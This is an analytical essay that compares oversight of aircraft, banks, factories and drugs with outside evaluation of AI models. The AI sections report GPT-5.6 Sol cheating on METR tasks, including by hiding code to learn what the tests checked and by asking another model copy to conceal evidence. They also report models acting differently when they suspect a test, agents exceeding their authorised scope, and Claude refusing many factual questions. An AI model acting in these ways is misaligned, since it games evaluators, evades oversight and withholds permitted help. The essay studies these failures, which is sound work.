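Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and that sensor gave false readings in both crashes.

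The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing's engineers did when acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. By the time of the MAX, the FAA had moved from authorising individual engineers to authorising whole companies, and Boeing appointed and managed the engineers who acted for the regulator. The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

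The committee documented four cases in which these engineers, known as authorized representatives, failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
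- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes of the meeting warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. Boeing didn't properly address them, and he didn't tell the FAA.
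- In 2017 and 2018 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft in which the alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work. That person took no action to inform the FAA.

The representative who spoke up in 2016 had identified the main causes of both crashes more than two years before the first one. He had enough access and his judgement was sound, but his warning never left the company. An obligation to tell the regulator, and protection for doing so, would have helped him more than greater technical independence. He had no clear obligation, since the committee acknowledged that not all of these failures to tell the FAA broke its rules. The 2013 case was different because the representative showed poor judgement in accepting the company's preferred description of the hazard.

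Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure". In answer to another question, 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The survey measured perceptions, and engineers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but figures like these should worry a regulator that relies on trustworthy people.

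The FAA had problems of its own. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. An outside body can lose its independence even if its technical staff keep theirs. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour after the specialists found problems, such as those with a rudder cable on the MAX and the Boeing 787's lightning protection.

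The committee studied one manufacturer after two disasters, so we can't learn from its report how often delegated engineers stopped a dangerous design. A different committee, which the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, judged the certification system basically sound and wanted to keep delegation. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 passed a law that gives the FAA a say in who represents it, forbids companies from interfering with those people, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

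An embedded evaluator doesn't work for the developer, so she has less to fear from its managers than Boeing's engineers had to fear from theirs. But she could easily repeat the mistake of 2016 if she reports a problem to a friendly engineer, hears that somebody is looking into it, and never finds out whether anyone fixed it.

### Bank examiners who work inside the bank

The largest American banks host teams of government examiners all year. Anthropic chose this comparison for its own evaluators. The examiners work for the regulator, which assigns and pays them. At national banks, federal law allows them to examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Few of them warned effectively about the 2008 financial crisis before it happened.

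In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, why the bank's examiners had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed the New York Fed's staff for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) and found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers pushed for consensus, and findings had lost most of their force by the time everyone agreed on them. Staff also told him that examiners stationed at banks deferred to the banks. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

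Beim's interviewees were explaining a disaster in hindsight, and may have preferred to remember warnings that were suppressed rather than warnings they missed. Still, they described two different failures. Deference to the bank affects what an examiner concludes, and it gets worse the longer the examiner is stationed there. The pressure for consensus came from the examiners' own employer, and would have weakened their findings even if they had never visited a bank. Rotating examiners could reduce the deference, but it would not reduce the pressure for consensus.

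Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, was one of the specialists who joined the New York Fed after his report. She started in late 2011 as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public in 2014.

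Segarra says she reviewed how Goldman handled conflicts of interest and found that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. One deal she examined was the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman advised El Paso while owning a large stake in the buyer. She says her superiors pressed her to change her finding and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed rejected this and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman said that it did have policies on conflicts of interest and that Segarra had applied to work there. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the law protecting whistleblowers didn't cover a complaint about advisory guidance, and no court ever decided whether she was right about Goldman.

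One of the recordings is informative whichever account is true. Goldman had done a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that the senior Fed official at Goldman considered legal but shady. Examiners questioned Goldman about it gently at a meeting. Afterwards, some of them worried that pressing harder might discourage the bank from volunteering such information in future. They had the legal power to demand the documents, yet they behaved as though their access depended on the bank's goodwill. An evaluator whose access does depend on goodwill has a much stronger reason to ask gently.

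The recordings come from one party to a dispute, and journalists selected the excerpts. Reading the examiners' findings would be the usual way to resolve it, but US bank examination reports are confidential. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better than the banking model in this respect, because METR can publish.

In "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak suggests three reasons why honest examiners come to see things as bankers do. Regulators tend to accept the views of people they see as similar to themselves, people with higher status, and people they know socially. None of this requires a bribe or the hope of a job. Kwak thinks these influences matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it, because a regulator then has to rely on whose opinion seems sensible. Questions about AI risk are often of that kind. Kwak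 recognises that his theory is hard to test. A regulator who agreed with bankers in 2005 may have absorbed their outlook, or may have been convinced by their arguments, as many economists with no ties to banks were.

### Does it help to keep examiners near, or to change them?

Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed timetable, so researchers can compare how the two regulators treat the same bank. In "Inconsistent Regulators" (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They seem to have given more weight to the condition of the local economy,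 and some had fewer resources.

This is good evidence for bringing in a second organisation from time to time. It is weaker evidence for rotating individuals within one organisation, because the difference was between the two regulators and would have remained even if each had rotated its staff. For AI developers, the equivalent would be alternating METR with another body that has different funders and a different history, rather than just having METR send new people.

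The other study, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela's "Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage" (2021), examined what happened when a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices, leaving supervisors farther from the banks. The banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. The information that local supervisors gathered was apparently worth more than any independence they lost by being close, since the closures should have made the banks safer if closeness had mainly led to capture. However, these supervisors worked near the banks rather than inside them, and capture may increase faster than information once a checker works inside the firm.

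The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to get the benefits of both closeness and turnover. It stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and a longstanding rule limits them to seven years at one site. The plant must provide office space and give an inspector the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the normal security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The commission recovers most of its budget through fees charged to plants, but a plant can't choose its inspector or legally withhold payment.

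Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's own inquiry concluded that its resident inspectors had known of symptoms such as clogged filters but had not realised what they meant. The inspectors had all the access they needed, no financial tie to the plant and a limited term, but they still misread the evidence, perhaps partly because they had seen the filters clog too many times.

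### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Bank and nuclear examiners don't depend on the firm for their pay, but private auditors usually do. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013).

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited the plant, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the state pollution regulator. Auditors competed for customers, and some charged less than proper measurements would have cost.

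The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left 240 of these under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which changed several things together:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
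- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Suppose every violation the auditors reported was real. Out of 100 plants, 59 were breaking the limit and the auditors reported 7 of them, which left 52 violators among the 93 plants with clean reports. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was in violation only from 59% to 52/93, or about 56%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.88, so the state learned almost nothing from the thousands of pages of audits it required.

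Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The drop in pollution matters because more accurate reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. The regulator could fine a plant, cut off its water and electricity or close it, and owners presumably expected it to act on true readings.

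Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported far more honestly at the plants in the new system. Their skill, equipment and character were the same in both places, so the experiment is unusually strong evidence that their incentives caused the dishonest reporting. They could easily get into the plants, and judging whether a number is above 150 takes little expertise. When they reported dishonestly, they either gave a false number or never measured at all.

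The experiment doesn't show which of the changes produced the result. Random assignment may have been enough, because auditors no longer had to please anyone to get their next job. Or fear of the repeat measurements might have made auditors honest even if the plants had kept paying them. Bonuses for accuracy started only in the second year, which gives some hint of their effect, but no group of plants received one change without the others. A developer that copied only the central pool could not assume it would get the same result.

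"The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018) reports a later experiment in which the same four economists more than doubled the number of official inspections at some Gujarat plants. Average pollution hardly changed, which rules out the simple explanation that plants just need more visits. The regulator had already been using what it knew to send inspectors to the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants where there was less to find.

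### Can payment alone bias a checker?

Evidence from the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012). Moody's ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. When Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Companies did not start choosing friendlier agencies between the two changes, so payment alone seems to have been enough to shift the ratings.

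Letting banks choose their rating agency later made matters worse. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages would go to another agency, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that AI companies pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and that a separately governed administrator choose and pay the evaluator. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund. The fee would have to be compulsory because voluntary funding leaves the payer with influence. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the money.

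METR refuses payment from AI companies, which addresses the problem that the bond study identified. But this doesn't stop companies from choosing their evaluators, and in Gujarat the auditor's hope of being chosen again may have mattered as much as the fee.

Medicine has the most evidence on a subtler kind of influence, in which the sponsor shapes the study without anyone falsifying anything. "Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome" (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

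| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry sponsorship against other funding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. In the last row, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their work.

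The reviewers also checked the quality of the studies by the usual criteria, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random and concealed who was getting which treatment. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most criteria and somewhat better on blinding, so poor technique can't explain the difference. More likely, companies choose questions their products will do well on. A trial can be impeccably run and still compare a new drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another favoured the sponsor's drug, though these drugs can't all be better than each other.

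Some of the overall gap may be innocent, since companies may pay for large trials only of their more promising drugs. The review compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random. But checking each trial for errors could not have revealed the more troubling explanation. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator has complete control of her methods but the developer decides what she tests.

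### The legal powers that AI evaluators lack

In all of these cases except drug research, the law required firms to accept some sort of check. Embedded evaluators are in an AI company because the company invited them.

| Checker | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Can the firm refuse? | Who reads the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorized representatives, 2016 | Boeing | Boeing | Not if it wants the aircraft certified | Boeing, and the FAA if someone tells it |
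| Resident bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | No | The regulator and the bank |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The regulator | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees | No | The public, apart from security matters |
| Gujarat auditors before the experiment | The plant | The plant | It can refuse an auditor but not an audit | The regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own donors | Yes | The public, apart from redactions |

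Bank examiners have the power to demand information, so a bank that withholds a document breaks the law, and the examiner's employer can punish it. An evaluator without that power can complain in her report or leave if a developer withholds a document. Leaving would draw attention, but it would also end the only outside scrutiny the company had. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility of exit clauses that let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out, an option that no bank or nuclear plant has.

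Legal powers also give findings consequences. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because the regulator could close them. METR can publish a finding, and investors or customers may react, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. The experiment made auditors more honest by changing their incentives, and that might well work for AI companies too. But without a regulator that can act on the findings, more honest audits might not change what the companies do.

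Voluntary access also creates a selection problem, because a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a voluntary system exposes the developers who take part to legal and reputational risks while shielding those who don't. Good reports on companies that chose to be examined would be weak evidence about the others.

International nuclear inspections are one precedent for giving the host some say. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends to check that the state isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the state's officials may accompany inspectors around the site. But the inspectors work under a treaty, and a state that objects to one inspector must still accept another.

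Legal powers are not enough, since the examiners at Goldman had them and hesitated to use them. They also can't supply a standard where none exists. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has a comparable limit for the chance that a model will deceive its developer, and a different team repeating a test might get a different result for legitimate reasons. A regulator would also struggle to assign evaluators at random because so few organisations can do the work.

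Some governments have begun to require outside checks. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Under the law, each developer must "annually retain a third party", so it hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

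## How do developers' own capability evaluations compare with those run from outside?

By the time the first auditors begin work under the Illinois law in 2028, developers will already have tested their own models, probably with better tools than the auditors have. A developer's evaluation tends to be more relevant than an outsider's because its staff can alter the model before testing it and examine its internals afterwards. Outsiders are freer to report an unwelcome result, but they still depend on the developer for the model and sometimes for the computing power to run it.

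### What a developer can do to its own model

An outside evaluator with black-box access, also called query access, can use a model only through an API, the interface offered to programmers. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Developers have since given some evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and a view of the model's written reasoning. But a developer's own staff don't have to ask for this access, and each kind can change a test result.

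During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses halfway through training, but only 20% at the end. It is unlikely to have forgotten that much, so the developer would suspect that it had learned to refuse. An outsider who saw only the final score might conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

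The developer can check how much refusals lowered a model's score by testing a version that doesn't refuse. If a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 50, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. METR (2025) raised this problem when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, and OpenAI published results for a version it had trained only to stop refusing.

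Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can also add skill. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, since an attacker who downloaded it could do the same. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on competitive hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI had also found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss fell short of that level, but this was weaker evidence because a serious attacker wouldn't use that version.

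A developer can also give the model more attempts and more computing power than an outside evaluator can. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in twenty, an evaluator who can run only one attempt will usually record a failure. With fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. METR asked OpenAI for graphs of how the biology and hacking scores rose with the computing power used during the test, because a curve that is still rising suggests that the test stopped too early. OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation.

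Access to the training data helps evaluators avoid the opposite mistake, overrating a model. If the test questions and their answers were in the data, the model may score well by remembering them. The system card, a report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5, has a section on decontamination, which means finding and removing such material. An outsider who can't search the data has to write new questions and keep them secret.

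### When the model recognises a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that query access has become less adequate since Casper and colleagues wrote, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested comes from a joint project by Apollo and OpenAI, which edited the reasoning that o3 wrote before it acted. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider who could see only o3's actions would have recorded the 13.2% rate and could not have known that o3's suspicion was lowering it.

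A model can recognise that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Both methods require access to a model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

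Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. At a minimum, Apollo wants them to have access to the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, to versions with reduced safeguards, and to fine-tuning. It suggests that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in isolated environments that protect the company's secrets.

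Apollo would benefit from this, since its business is testing models. However, its argument relies on experiments that developers ran or took part in, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own testing. A more serious doubt is whether the internal signals measure what researchers think they measure. A signal labelled "test awareness" might partly track whether a situation seems fictional, and suppressing it could change the model's behaviour for reasons other than reduced test awareness. This is a reason to let several groups study the signals, which requires access to them.

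### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

An outsider may also get a misleading result because of the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the games. In September 2026 it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

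Both tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of dropping the early part.

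ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

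The standard scores rise with effort, but those in the other column barely change, which suggests that much of the extra thinking in the standard runs went into recovering what Astra had already worked out. Someone who saw only the standard scores would probably conclude that Astra needs to think hard to win these games. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Astra scored 62.7% when it played under the same conditions as other companies' models, which all got a plain interface and had to decide for themselves what to remember. It scored 99.9% with the equipment its maker built for it. Evaluators need the first kind of score to track progress from one model to the next, because the conditions stay the same. To find out whether a model is dangerous, they need the second kind, since a criminal would use the best set-up available. Neither score measures general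 intelligence, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra's had reached human level.

The two scores are easy to confuse. OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated. People then compared that figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage did this. The comparison suggests an improvement of 92 points from Sol to Astra, but the improvement on the standard harness was 55 points.

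### The developer's complaint

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of Sol's poor performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's staff switched on two settings that the company uses in its own products, which preserve the reasoning and condense the history. With these settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

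This is good evidence for developers' common complaint that outsiders underestimate a model because they don't know how to use it. OpenAI added that it had previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to discarded reasoning. ARC Prize deliberately chose a plain harness to make comparisons fair, but an outsider testing for dangerous abilities could limit a model in the same way by accident and wrongly report that it was safe.

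The complaint is a better reason to give outsiders good advice than to rely on the developer, because any paying customer could have used both settings. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. OpenAI has also given METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding software.

A developer's incentives can also affect which low scores it investigates. Sol's low score on puzzle games was embarrassing, and OpenAI's staff looked for an explanation. A low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge would be welcome, so the company would have less reason to ask whether the harness had caused it. Its staff might still check, as Wallace's group did with gpt-oss.

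Outside evaluators also learn less about how a model achieves its score when they adopt the developer's set-up. With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize gets a higher score but can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could not settle on an estimate of the model's time horizon, even though it had access to the unedited reasoning. OpenAI had provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, and updated answers to some of METR's questions about risk. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

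METR used a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were more than 100 of them, and they would take a person anything from a few minutes to a whole day. Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

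| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. To see how the rule for scoring cheating can matter so much, suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the cheated tasks are ignored. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so tasks of this length are within the model's reach only if cheating counts as success.

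Each rule has some justification. Counting a copied answer as a success seems wrong, because the model hasn't shown that it can write the program. But the attempt doesn't show that it can't, since the model may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. And if we are worried about hacking, finding the hidden answer may be the ability we most want to measure. Leaving out the cheated attempts avoids the question, but removes the results of several long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

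METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. METR's judgement therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own testing, so its agreement with OpenAI should count for less than it would have if METR's own measurement had worked.

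More debatably, METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less. A critic could reply that catching clumsy cheating tells us little about whether OpenAI would catch a model that was trying hard to hide. METR partly concedes this. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade the monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

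OpenAI's staff could have done the same three calculations. A company that published only one could have chosen 11.3 hours for a risk report or 270 hours for an advertisement, and defended either. METR published all three and explained why it distrusted them. There is no agreed right answer to check them against, as there was none for the gravitational-wave detectors of the 1970s, so readers are better off knowing how much the result depends on the rule.

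### What the reports leave out

Developers can report selectively without misstating any result, by testing only what they want to talk about. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in evaluations of AI's social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers. Their paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covers 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 third-party sources and interviews with developers. It describes the developers' reporting as sparse and often superficial, and declining in some areas, such as environmental impact. The blogger Unbug (2026), summarising the paper, writes that academics and nonprofits did better on bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups.

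The environmental finding is a warning that a developer's superior knowledge doesn't help the public when the developer has no reason to share it. A developer knows how much electricity it used to train a model, while outsiders mostly have to guess. Social effects differ from dangerous capabilities, though, and Reuel's group notes that evaluations of general capabilities are widespread. Developers may report more fully where they expect regulators or customers to ask.

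Readers also need to know the conditions of a test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for recording them, covering who the evaluators were, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each disclosed this information, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully). The average was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and much worse on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process, such as who selected and paid the evaluators (0.15). Only seven reports mentioned access and resources at all. None listed what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

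Reports from outside bodies scored only slightly higher than those from developers. The seven outside reports averaged about 0.98, and the thirteen developer reports about 0.80. With so few reports and such a simple scale, the gap may not be meaningful. All three reports that disclosed anything about selection or conflicts of interest came from developers, and those disclosures mostly concerned the people hired for human comparison tests. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing, so a careful evaluation with a short write-up would score low.

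METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that outside evaluators can do better at disclosing the conditions they work under. It lists what OpenAI provided and begins with a note on METR's independence. There, METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. According to METR, they were checking for confidential information, and their review changed no conclusions. METR adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

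### Who decides what counts as dangerous

A developer may disclose its tests but not the pass mark. METR's review of gpt-oss is a well-documented example because METR later published how OpenAI responded to its advice. OpenAI had asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. Some of the adopted suggestions improved the tests. OpenAI ran extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, and trained the model on similar material to see how well the model could do.

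ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests. A model that also passed this one might have to count as "High" risk. But METR couldn't find out what score would lead to that decision. OpenAI first told METR that it decides holistically, by weighing test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

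Holistic judgement may be a reasonable way to decide, since one test can be faulty. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, for example, overestimated models' performance. But if outsiders don't know the threshold, they can't tell whether the company moved it after seeing the score. METR suggested that a developer could show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before it runs the tests, and update them regularly.

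OpenAI chose to have the experiment reviewed rather than independently repeated because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for large-scale fine-tuning. This was a reasonable way to get useful criticism quickly, but it meant that METR could improve the experiment without being able to check independently whether the model was dangerous. METR was also not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

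Developers can use knowledge of their own failures to design highly relevant tests, but the results can be similarly hard for outsiders to judge. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when it faces a hard or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. To interpret Astra's result, a reader would need to know the number of trials. As a rule of thumb, no failures in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. It would also help to know whether Astra had trained on anything similar and whether it recognised that it was being tested.

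One way to reduce these problems is to separate the people who design a test from the people who run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider four possible sources of new tests: governments, governments working with contractors, third parties with grants, and the AI companies themselves. They think the choice should depend on who has the necessary information and skill, and on conflicts of interest. A company could then run a test for which others had written the tasks and set the pass mark, but it would still control how much effort it put into running it.

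### What happened when two rivals tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. Each had a developer's skill and no reason to favor the other, so the exercise gives some idea of whether general expertise can make up for not having built the model. Most of the tests examined the models' tendencies rather than their capabilities.

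Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping secrets they were instructed to protect, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. In tests of whether the models made up facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions.

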